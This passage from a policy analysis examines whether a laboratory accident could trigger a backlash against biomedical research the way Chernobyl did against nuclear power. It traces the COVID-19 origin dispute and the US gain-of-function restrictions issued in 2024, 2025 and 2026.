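The number of deaths doesn't predict the response. The 1977 outbreak led to no restrictions, though it may have killed hundreds of thousands of people, while the 2014 incidents harmed nobody and led to a three-year pause. Whether someone already had a policy ready seems to have mattered more. Kefauver had a bill before the thalidomide disaster, the World Health Organization was closing smallpox laboratories before Parker died, Congress had regulated listed pathogens before the anthrax letters, and critics had been calling for limits on bird flu experiments before 2014.

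Demand for the product also seems to have protected some fields. Americans wanted a polio vaccine in 1955 and defenses against anthrax in 2001 badly enough that vaccination resumed and research expanded. But American utilities in the late 1970s had little need for more reactors. Many biomedical researchers could expect demand to protect their work, but those whose experiments have a distant or disputed benefit could not.

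### Why these cases can't establish a rule

People remember these cases largely because of what happened afterwards. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike published an analysis of 3,921 infections caught in laboratories, more than 150 of them fatal. Hardly any led to new restrictions on a whole field. Any estimate of how often accidents cause a backlash has to include these infections, which make it look very rare. But most of them affected only the person working with the organism, so they are weak evidence of what would follow a large outbreak.

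The eight cases, one of which involved no accident, are also too few and too varied to properly test one explanation against another. Thalidomide was a commercial drug, the anthrax letters were a crime, and Gelsinger had volunteered for a risky treatment. Public knowledge of the cause, demand for the product and a ready-made policy could each explain part of the pattern.

The absence of a wider backlash is weak evidence that one is unlikely. Five of the cases began with research or research materials, if one includes the 1977 outbreak, and none led to restrictions across biomedicine. But even if the true chance of such restrictions were 45 percent in each case, five cases in a row would pass without them about 5 percent of the time, so we can't confidently rule out even that high a figure. This calculation assumes that the five cases are independent and typical, which they aren't.

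None of these cases was the disaster that biosecurity writers have in mind, a pandemic that the public knows began in a laboratory. The 1977 outbreak was a pandemic, but few people connected it with research at the time. The Birmingham death had a known source, but only one other person, Parker's mother, caught the disease, and she survived. COVID-19 is closer because many Americans blame a laboratory for it, but its origin is still in dispute. The United States has tightened its restrictions since 2025 without waiting for that dispute to be settled.

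## Restrictions on pathogen research in the United States since COVID-19

The American restrictions that followed COVID-19 are the closest thing to a direct test of the warning to biologists. But nobody has shown that a laboratory accident happened, so the restrictions show only how one government reacted to a suspected accident. The reaction to a proven one might well be harsher.

### The dispute over the origin of the virus

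Doctors identified the first known cases of COVID-19 in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Traders at a market there sold live wild animals, and the city also has a leading center for research on bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. No one has found an infected animal from the market or proof that the institute had the virus before the outbreak.

Most of the virologists and evolutionary biologists who have published on the question think the virus passed to people from wild or farmed animals. In 2022 the biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues showed that the earliest known patients lived unusually close to the market, even those with no known connection to it. Swabs from some of its stalls contained genetic traces of both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Skeptics reply that doctors may have searched hardest for cases near the market, and that an infected shopper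 could have carried the virus in. In a survey published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists and other specialists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research-related accident 21 percent.

Supporters of a laboratory origin, such as the molecular biologist Alina Chan, doubt it is a coincidence that the pandemic began in a city with such an institute. They also point out that the institute did some of its work at fairly low biosafety levels and that China has refused to release records. Republicans on a House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that the virus probably came from a laboratory, and since April 2025 the White House website has presented this as fact.

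Intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. By January 2025, the FBI favored a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the CIA and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. In a 2023 summary, four other American agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural origin, also with low confidence. German newspapers reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 percent. An expert group that advises the World Health Organization said in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed toward an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not provided the information it requested.

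A "laboratory origin" could also mean that scientists altered the virus, that they stored a natural virus that escaped, or that they caught one while collecting samples from bats. Most American agencies judged in 2023 that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. A ban on gain-of-function research would have prevented only an accident with an altered virus. Better containment might have stopped a stored virus from escaping, and better protection for field workers might have prevented an infection during sampling.

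### From a canceled grant to the 2024 policy

The first American restriction came in April 2020, when NIH canceled a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, the organization led by Peter Daszak that had passed money to the Wuhan institute. A government inspector later found that NIH had canceled it improperly. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, saying they had failed to monitor the Wuhan work properly. By then, Congress had restricted funding for research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China, and Florida had banned research likely to create enhanced ones.

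National rules took longer, appearing in May 2024. A *Science* news report, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), says COVID-19 and worries about US-funded studies in Wuhan spurred them. But some tightening was likely even without the pandemic, because in January 2020, when few people outside China had heard of the new virus, US officials had already asked NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, to re-examine the oversight of risky pathogen research.

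The 2024 policy extended special reviews to more experiments. It covered two kinds of federally funded research: work on listed agents that someone could misuse, and work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. The second kind needed approval from a federal department as well as from the researcher's institution. The policy prohibited neither kind, and it was narrower than a proposal that many scientists had criticized the year before.

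People who had wanted stricter oversight were fairly satisfied. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects. According to a commentary described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the new rules were the clearest in the world but should also cover research without federal money. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, had a better opinion of the existing system, and in Senate testimony that July she called American oversight of pathogen research arguably the most rigorous anywhere (Wolinetz, 2024).

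Other scientists thought the effort was misdirected. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Undark that policymakers were worrying about research far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in nature. Some researchers also objected that American laboratories were being penalized for alleged lapses in China. This is close to the definition of backlash, though in 2024 the laboratories mostly faced additional review.

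### The order of May 2025 and the suspended projects

The government gave institutions a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025 (United States Government, 2024). By then Donald Trump had returned to office, and on the first day of his term the White House had told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* had already called the outlook for the oversight system uncertain for that reason.

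On May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to start, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. The order required officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In a fact sheet issued with the order, the White House mentioned Trump's long-held view that COVID-19 came from the Wuhan institute, so the suspected accident helped to motivate the order.

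In June 2025, NIH told researchers how it would carry out the order. The agency defined the dangerous category as research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts had already complained that the order's wording was vague enough to stop useful and fairly safe studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

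NIH then suspended 40 projects. The most detailed account is Sara Reardon's July 2026 story in *Science*, which the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 translated as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so specialists don't usually think of it as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Other suspensions puzzled scientists even more because the projects didn't use pathogens directly, but examined the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses. NIH has since suspended at least several more studies.

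The tuberculosis projects are probably the best evidence for the fourth step of the biosecurity writers' argument, that restrictions would reach beneficial research. Tuberculosis kills more than 1.2 million people a year, and nobody suspects that research on it caused COVID-19. Officials may have suspended the projects because studies of drug resistance can resemble attempts to create it when judged by a short definition. Some of the experiments may still have been risky, since a drug-resistant strain would be much harder to treat if it escaped.

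The suspension was supposed to be short. The order called for a replacement policy by early September 2025, but the White House did not approve one until July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. NIH grants often last four or five years, so a researcher whose work was suspended in the summer of 2025 had lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of a grant's term before the new rules appeared. The owners of Japan's idle reactors had a similar wait after Fukushima.

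### The policy of July 2026

The White House released the new policy on July 28, 2026. In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) separates research into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially have the same outcomes | Allowed if an independent board finds that it is not in the prohibited category |
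| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky life sciences research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

An experiment has to meet two conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. First, it must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or have a substantial risk of achieving one:

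- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- helping it survive or spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large losses to farming and trade.

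The second condition matters a great deal because the first is so broad. Taken alone, the seven outcomes could describe much ordinary microbiology. Earlier policies relied on lists of agents or on a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the new policy applies to all biological agents, and the official definition includes microbes that only harm plants or spoil food.

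Some of the prohibitions have little to do with COVID-19. One covers "mirror life," hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural organisms, which some scientists fear could threaten all other life. According to 虎嗅网, no government had formally banned such research before, and some scientists think a ban is premature. Another prohibition covers extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. The 2024 policy would have required the strictest review for such research, but a funder could still have approved it.

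A single independent board will review doubtful proposals from all agencies. It will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, law enforcement, ethics and other fields, and the government will publish their names. The board is supposed to give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the final decision.

Some advocates of oversight had asked for parts of this system well before the order, much as happened with the American drug law of 1962. A 2022 article by David Relman, Lipsitch and others recommended bringing outside experts into the reviews and applying the same review to all federal agencies, according to Stanford CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*. Senator Rand Paul proposed an independent board in a 2024 bill.

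A researcher or institution that breaks the rules could immediately lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This can happen even if a researcher fails to notice that an experiment has produced a prohibited result. Anyone who does notice must stop the experiment at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Institutions must also accept that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, which could expose them to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

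The ban on work in countries of concern covers life sciences research in general. A cancer study in such a country could therefore be ineligible for federal funding even if it used no pathogens. Officials must publish a list of the foreign entities. 虎嗅网 names China as one of the countries of concern. The policy still allows collaboration in other countries if the foreign institution meets American safety standards.

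The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defenses against biological weapons. Agency heads can ask for a faster review of research needed in a declared emergency or critical to national security. Purely computational research, including work with AI, remains eligible unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

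The ban mostly does not cover research done without federal money. But an institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report each year on any privately funded experiments of this kind, and the government says it will explore ways to regulate private work.

### Deadlines in the fall of 2026

The length of the pause depends on how quickly officials carry out the policy. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects can go forward for review only after agencies have issued their guidance and set up the board. The government set a deadline of 90 days for the board and 120 days for the guidance. Those deadlines fell on October 18 and November 17 if counted from the policy's approval, or eight days later if counted from its release. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, which would extend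 that deadline into January 2027.

In September, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the projects as paused. By early December there were no reports of final guidance, a working board or an end to the pause, though agencies may have acted without attracting attention. If the pause was still in force, it had lasted about a year and a half. Even a board that worked promptly could then take three months to review each project, and might reject some.

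NIH is also revising its general laboratory safety rules, the successors to the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research." The agency accepted comments until October 19. The draft could ease the burden on many laboratories, so American policy since the pandemic has not moved entirely toward restriction.

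### Supporters and critics

The health department (HHS) defends the policy on the grounds that taxpayers should not pay for research that could endanger them. In a press release, it argues that the new system replaces weak oversight with enforceable rules while protecting work on vaccines, treatments and tests. In the same release, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says that the "overwhelming majority of biomedical research" greatly benefits society, and that close scrutiny of the riskiest part will strengthen public trust. The biosecurity writers who cite nuclear power make much the same argument for acting before a disaster. Bhattacharya also objected in the Wall Street Journal to letting funding agencies judge their own projects.

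The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, an ASM executive, welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American standards. But he told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that at home the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Better facilities and training would also address accidents with natural pathogens, which a ban on altering pathogens would not.

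Lipsitch, now at Stanford, was less satisfied than in 2024. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an excerpt from Reardon's story, quotes him as saying that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive." The wording supports this concern. A lenient official could decide that hardly any experiment would cause serious harm to society, while a strict one could point out that the definition requires only that an experiment "could" do so, and that it counts economic losses and the release of dangerous information as harm.

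The policy is just as unclear about benefits. A footnote says officials should weigh a study's contribution to medical products against its possible harm, but the policy doesn't explain how a large benefit would affect a flat prohibition. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal preparedness office, nevertheless calls the result "a single, clear standard."

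Gronvall went further and said the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. The government's intentions are hard to know, and Bhattacharya's statement suggests otherwise. But the rules could discourage research whatever their purpose. Gronvall also noted that researchers often can't predict an experiment's result, which is why they do it. A scientist who wrongly declares a project safe could lose five years of funding and get the university into trouble, a much greater loss than choosing another topic. Many scientists might therefore avoid experiments that the board would have approved.

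### Limits on the emerging-diseases network

The restrictions spread from laboratories to fieldwork amid a dispute over virus hunting. In 2020 NIH created the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases, a network of scientists studying how outbreaks start in places where new diseases are likely to appear. EcoHealth Alliance led one of the original centers. NIH ended the network in 2025 after calling it "unsafe."

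Congress made NIH restore its network for studying emerging diseases for at least another year, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), an excerpt from an October news story. Amy Morrison, who studies dengue and the insects that carry it in Peru, was among the scientists invited back and at first thought the message was fake. But the revived network is not allowed to search for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers say defeats much of its purpose.

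Such a limit could reduce risk, because people who collect samples from bats can become infected, and a collection of unknown viruses creates a risk wherever it is stored. If COVID-19 began with fieldwork, limiting collection would address the cause more directly than banning gain-of-function research. If the virus came from the wildlife trade, however, the government has restricted some of the research that could help to find the next such virus. Because the origin of COVID-19 is uncertain, it is hard to say whether this rule makes a pandemic more or less likely.

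### The share of biomedical research affected

The suspended projects are a tiny part of American biomedical research. NIH makes more than 58,000 awards a year, so 40 projects are about 0.07 percent of them. If each cost $600,000 a year, roughly the average for an NIH research project, they would total $24 million, or 0.05 percent of the agency's budget of about $48 billion. Adding the full budget of the emerging-diseases network, originally about $17 million a year, brings the total to less than 0.1 percent. The share of all federal biomedical funding is even smaller, because the Defense Department and other agencies also pay for research.

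These figures exclude projects that researchers abandoned or never proposed. But even if the rules had stopped ten times as many projects as NIH suspended, they would have affected less than 1 percent of its awards. The burden is much heavier within a specialty, since 20 projects are a much larger share of tuberculosis research than 40 are of biomedicine. A laboratory that depends on a single grant may have to lay off staff if it is suspended.

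The paperwork requirement covers much more research than the ban. Anyone applying for federal life sciences money, including a cancer biologist or an ecologist, must determine whether the proposed work is dangerous gain-of-function research and confirm the answer in writing. Institutions must make such statements as well (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. NIH alone funds around 10,000 new research projects in a typical year, so auditing the full quarter could mean checking thousands of harmless proposals.

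One part of the policy requires every institution with federal life sciences funding to set up a review committee of at least five experts, but another part requires this only of institutions whose research might be dangerous. The broader requirement could be expensive for a small college that studies frogs, for example. Most biologists will probably just have to fill out a form and take an annual training course, which is annoying but much less serious than what happened to companies that built reactors.

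### Cuts with other causes

Biomedical research has also faced much larger threats since 2025, and not all of them stem from a suspected laboratory accident. NIH canceled more than 2,000 grants in the first half of 2025, many because officials objected to research on diversity, gender or vaccine hesitancy. The administration froze money for several universities over their handling of antisemitism. In August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind the best-known COVID-19 vaccines. That decision was arguably a backlash to the pandemic, but it concerned the vaccines rather than the origin of the virus.

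Another dispute in late 2026 concerns how the government awards grants in every field. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) and 70 other organizations asked Congress to block a regulation proposed by the White House budget office. AIBS (2026) says the regulation would expose NIH grants to political interference. In *Paused but Not Stopped*, an appeal from the American Society for Cell Biology, Wilson (2026) warns that the protections holding back the changes expire on December 11.

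The White House's May 2025 proposal to cut NIH's budget by about $18 billion, or 40 percent, is the hardest case to classify. The White House justified the cut partly by accusing NIH of funding risky research, and it mentioned the grants that had reached the Wuhan institute. This is the best evidence for the strong form of the warning, because the White House used a suspected accident in one specialty as a reason to cut funding for all of them. But it also complained about wasteful spending and ideology. It proposed deep cuts at science agencies that had nothing to do with viruses, such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, so it would probably have sought a large cut to NIH anyway.

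Congress rejected the proposed cut and kept NIH's budget roughly level. The cut would have been about 750 times the estimated yearly cost of the suspended projects. Suspicion about Wuhan helped opponents of science funding make their case, but the restrictions that clearly resulted from it were far smaller than the proposed cut, and lawmakers protected most of the field.

### Other countries

Few other governments seem to have reacted to the suspicions about Wuhan as the United States did. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, the 2022 article by Relman, Lipsitch and others, found that few countries had policies that fully dealt with such research. Canada requires life sciences institutions to have dual-use policies that its public health agency has approved. In Germany, the national science academy encouraged institutions to create review committees, and many did, though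 the law didn't require it.

Canada also requires licenses for laboratories that handle most human pathogens, whoever funds the work. Its rules therefore cover private research that the American ban leaves out, but they rely on permits and supervision rather than a ban. China's leaders called for faster work on a biosecurity law early in the pandemic, and the country adopted one in October 2020. The law sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the more dangerous kinds. China tightened its rules even though it denied that a laboratory had caused the outbreak.

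American politics explains much of the difference. More than half of Americans already believed in 2021 that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but Joe Biden's administration responded with broader reviews. The funding ban came only after an election brought in a president who blamed the Wuhan institute, as did most of his party's voters. A future administration could narrow the American definition or speed up the reviews without new legislation, because the ban rests on an executive order and a policy that officials must review at least every four years.

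## Structural differences between power plants and laboratories

American restrictions since COVID-19 have so far affected a much smaller part of biomedicine than the comparison with nuclear power would suggest. Differences between reactors and laboratories help explain this, although a few of them could make a future backlash worse.

| | Nuclear power | Pathogen research | Likely effect on backlash |
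| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | Billions of dollars per plant, over a decade or more | Mostly grants of a few million dollars | Weaker |
| Who pays | Utilities and their customers | Largely governments | Likelier, but easier to reverse |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas and other sources | None for new medicines, some for risky experiments | Weaker for medicine, likelier for risky work |
| Tracing the cause | Radiation usually points to its source | Often uncertain | Different: less predictable |
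| Worst harm | Thousands of projected deaths | Possibly millions | Likelier, if people blame research |
| Risky part | The reactor itself | A small share with unclear limits | Weaker for most biologists |
| Organized rivals | Fossil-fuel companies and miners | Campaign groups and politicians | Weaker |
| Ability to move | Very little | Considerable | Weaker worldwide, with little gain in safety |

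### Size of investment and source of funding

Vogtle 3 and 4, the newest large American reactors, together cost about $35 billion, so each cost as much as nearly 6,000 five-year NIH projects at $600,000 a year. A company that can't use its reactor may go bankrupt, as Public Service Company of New Hampshire did in 1988 while its finished reactor at Seabrook waited for a license. Since a long delay could ruin investors, even a small chance of one was reason to avoid nuclear power, whether or not they expected a ban. A canceled grant can ruin a laboratory, but it doesn't threaten NIH or stop a cancer researcher from applying for the next grant.

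Some laboratory buildings are more like reactors because they are expensive and opposition can delay them for years. Boston University finished a center for research on dangerous diseases in 2008 for about $200 million, but lawsuits and local opposition kept its BSL-4 laboratory from starting work until 2018. A backlash could therefore discourage new high-containment buildings, much as one did reactors, even if ordinary projects recovered quickly.

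Public funding makes research easier to restrict than nuclear power. A government that wants to close reactors usually has to pass a law or refuse a permit, and it may have to compensate the owners. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay its utilities about €2.4 billion over the phase-out that followed Fukushima. NIH can suspend a project it funds by sending a letter. Researchers can challenge the loss of a grant in court, but they don't own a plant that the government would have to compensate them for.

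The same officials can also restore the money, as they did when the 2014 pause ended. A utility that has abandoned a half-built reactor can't restart it so easily.

### Substitutes for electricity and medicine

Governments could give up reactors more easily than biomedical research because coal and gas plants produce the same electricity. France, Japan and South Korea had little fuel of their own and kept building reactors after Chernobyl, which supports this explanation. Patients have no source of new treatments other than research, which should make voters and politicians reluctant to restrict medicine as a whole.

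People notice a blackout immediately but may never notice that a treatment arrived ten years late. American drug approvals fell for decades after 1962, yet the economist Sam Peltzman had trouble naming an important drug that patients were missing. The lack of a substitute probably protects medicine best when people know what they would lose, as parents did with the polio vaccine in 1955.

Risky experiments, unlike medicine in general, often have substitutes. Critics have proposed working with weakened viruses or studying parts of a virus in a test tube, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Federal reviewers approved one risky project with changes after the 2014 pause ended, but its funding then went to alternative approaches. Some virologists told the magazine that prestigious journals may favor experiments with real viruses over computer simulations,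 so researchers may choose risky methods even when safer ones would work as well.

Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits of such work on influenza had not appeared. If they are right, a ban would do patients very little harm. Defenders reply that basic knowledge has value that nobody can calculate in advance. The virologist Michael Imperiale and two coauthors argued in 2014 that this value could justify taking more risk. This argument is hard to make to a frightened public, so the existence of substitutes for this research makes lasting limits on it more likely.

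### Tracing an outbreak to its source

Radiation is easy to detect, so accidents that release it are hard to hide. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Governments later expanded their networks of monitoring stations. In the fall of 2017, these stations detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, a metal produced in reactors, over much of Europe. Wind models pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak plant reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Russian authorities repeatedly denied that Mayak was responsible.

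Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, then examined air filters from Vienna. Ruthenium has several isotopes, which are atoms of different weights, and a reactor produces a different mix of them than nature does. Four filters from before and after the release had the natural mix. The ruthenium on the filter from the week of the cloud matched used fuel from a Russian-designed power reactor, and didn't match material left over from making plutonium for weapons. The researchers concluded, without Russia's help, that the ruthenium most likely came from Mayak.

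Outbreaks rarely leave evidence of their source as clear as that left by a reactor accident. A pathogen multiplies and changes as it spreads, the first patients may never see a doctor, and most of the viruses that laboratories study also exist in nature. The source is easiest to find when a disease has disappeared outside laboratories, as smallpox had before Janet Parker caught it in 1978.

Institutions also keep poor records of accidents. The journalist Alison Young told the podcast 80,000 Hours that no universal system tracks laboratory infections. In the summer of 2019, a government-run biomedical complex in Lanzhou, China, failed to disinfect its waste properly and exposed thousands of people to the bacteria that cause brucellosis. The authorities took a month to find and fix the problem and four months to tell the public, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

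Governments and scientists sometimes have reasons to keep the cause of an outbreak unclear. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues recount in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat and even had stray dogs killed. Boris Yeltsin admitted 13 years later that the military had caused the outbreak.

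After the 1977 influenza outbreak, Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. A 2006 paper reported influenza in meltwater from Siberian lakes, which seemed to support a natural explanation. Two years later, critics showed that this virus had come from a laboratory too. The laboratory explanation for the outbreak became widely accepted only around 2009.

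Dhawan and colleagues also looked for warning signs that could help investigators. They collected reports of 70 laboratory accidents from 1901 to 2024 and studied seven well-known outbreaks in detail, including the one caused by the faulty Cutter polio vaccine. From these they drew 33 indicators, such as an unusual strain, an odd pattern of spread or earlier safety problems nearby. Each of the seven outbreaks had 13 to 19 of these indicators, and COVID-19 had 19.

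This doesn't mean there is a 58 percent chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Interpreting the score requires knowing how natural outbreaks score, and some of the indicators are common in those too. For example, China was slow to tell the public about SARS in 2002 and 2003, although that epidemic began with animals.

Better evidence on the origin of COVID-19 may exist, but governments have not released it. WHO (2025) has asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about the city's laboratories. It also asked other governments for their intelligence reports, without success, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. In February 2026, 23 former members of WHO's expert group wrote in Nature's *COVID's origins* that nobody can be certain of the origin without more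 data.

The argument over COVID's origins continues in the United States. According to *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026), the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, revived it in July 2026. In November, a retired CIA officer disputed the government's claim that it could not release more of its intelligence on the subject (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

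Uncertainty about the cause may have protected virologists after 1977, but not after COVID-19. Gillum (2025), who has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years, writes that the lack of clear answers led to speculation, and that new federal restrictions followed.

An unknown cause also makes it harder to end a backlash. Investigators explained the accident at Three Mile Island within seven months, so regulators could write rules to address each cause. Officials who don't know how a pandemic began can't do the same, and researchers can't show that they have fixed the problem. When an outbreak is hard to trace, the reaction is therefore less predictable and may last longer, but it is not necessarily weaker.

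### Projected deaths from Chernobyl and excess deaths from COVID-19

One of the broadest projections for Chernobyl is 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. By comparison, WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died worldwide from 2020 to 2023 than expected from past trends. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths in those years.

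The estimate of excess deaths from the pandemic is about 1,400 times the projection for Chernobyl. The ratio is even larger per year, at 5.5 million deaths to 200. Excess deaths include people who died when the pandemic disrupted their health care, while the Chernobyl projection counts only cancer deaths, but no reasonable adjustment for this would close the gap. A reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, whereas a virus multiplies in every person it infects.

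The deaths from COVID-19 were also much easier to notice than those from Chernobyl. According to *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a briefing from WHO's cancer agency (IARC), radiation from the accident would account for about 0.01 percent of cancer deaths in Europe, too few to detect in national statistics. In 2021, deaths from all causes worldwide were almost 18 percent above the expected number.

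More deaths should make a severe backlash more likely, but only if people blame research for them. Past accidents in both fields show that the number of deaths alone doesn't determine the response. A death from COVID-19 looks the same whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory, so people can't work out whom to blame from the number of deaths.

### Separating risky research from the rest

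Critics of pathogen research have to decide which part of biomedicine to oppose, whereas critics of nuclear power could oppose the whole reactor. This should protect most biologists, since only a small part of biomedicine could start a pandemic. But that part is hard to define. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that gain-of-function methods have also produced pest-resistant crops and cancer treatments that strengthen a patient's immune cells.

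The New Atlantis explains why each obvious way to write a rule has gaps. A list of dangerous pathogens would miss a harmless one that an experiment makes dangerous. A rule based on researchers' intentions would miss accidents like one in Australia, where scientists who wanted to control mice with a contraceptive virus unexpectedly produced a deadlier mousepox. A rule about gain-of-function methods would miss experiments meant to weaken a virus that could already cause a pandemic, even though the virus could escape before the experiments succeeded.

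Officials have applied restrictions on risky research both too narrowly and too broadly. EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus project, part of which took place in Wuhan, fell outside both the 2014 pause and the reviews that replaced it. Since 2025, officials have suspended tuberculosis projects that few specialists consider a pandemic risk.

The risky part of biomedical research is also politically easy to restrict because it is small. Banning every reactor would have eliminated about a fifth of the United States' electricity supply, but a government can stop 40 research projects without most voters noticing. Because risky research can be separated from the rest, a backlash is weaker for biomedicine as a whole but more likely for the specialists concerned.

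### Who would gain from a slowdown

Biomedical research has no commercial rival like the coal industry, which took advantage of Chernobyl. Researchers in other fields might receive some of the money that virologists lose, but they have little reason to campaign for a ban that might later affect them.

The most active opponents of pathogen research are campaign groups. In April 2020, the White Coat Waste Project, which opposes government-funded experiments on animals, publicized NIH's support for the Wuhan institute. U.S. Right to Know, which published Kamb's article, also campaigns on pesticides and processed food. Such groups can find damaging documents and attract attention, but they have far less money than the coal industry had.

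Biomedicine also has richer defenders than nuclear power did. The drug industry spends more on lobbying in Washington than almost any other industry, and patients' groups and universities lobby for research too. But few drug companies need experiments that make viruses more dangerous, so they might defend medical research without defending virologists. The lack of a large commercial rival makes a backlash against all of biomedicine less likely, but it protects this risky specialty less than it protects the rest of the field.

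### Moving research abroad or to private funding

Scientists and much of their work can move, whereas a utility can't move a reactor and can sell electricity only where power lines reach. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for the field. Private donors and other countries also supported it. This shows that a field can survive a federal funding limit. However, moral objections prompted that limit, not an accident, and private donors might be less willing to support research that many people blame for a pandemic.

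Other countries may continue risky research even if the United States stops. In a 2015 article described by Lab Manager, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and two biosecurity specialists worried about a kind of arms race, in which countries tolerate dangerous experiments for fear of falling behind. Fukuyama said that such research, unlike nuclear weapons, doesn't require large laboratories. In August 2026, a former senior health official in the Trump administration said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* that the number of laboratories doing this kind of research had increased, but gave no count.

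Because research can move abroad, a national backlash does less damage to science worldwide. But this does little for an American virologist who can't leave, and it may not make anyone safer. If research moves to places with weaker rules, a national ban could make another accident more likely, which would give the public a new reason to distrust the field.

### Why the comparison may understate the danger

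Chernobyl affected the politics of countries where hardly anyone could identify a victim. A laboratory accident that caused a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would kill people in every country, and millions of families could blame the same institution for a relative's death. In a 2019 article for CSIS, the biochemist Rocco Casagrande warned that one fatal accident could "reverse decades of biomedical research."

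Proof of the cause could also change how people judge the deaths. lc (2022) compared the reactions to Three Mile Island and COVID-19 in a blog post about AI, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. In the comments, lc argued that people see a meltdown as something that should never happen and blame officials for it, while few voters expect a government to prevent a pandemic. This is only a blogger's opinion, but it fits Slovic's idea that people can treat an accident as a signal. If people learned that scientists had caused a pandemic, they might judge it as they judge a meltdown.

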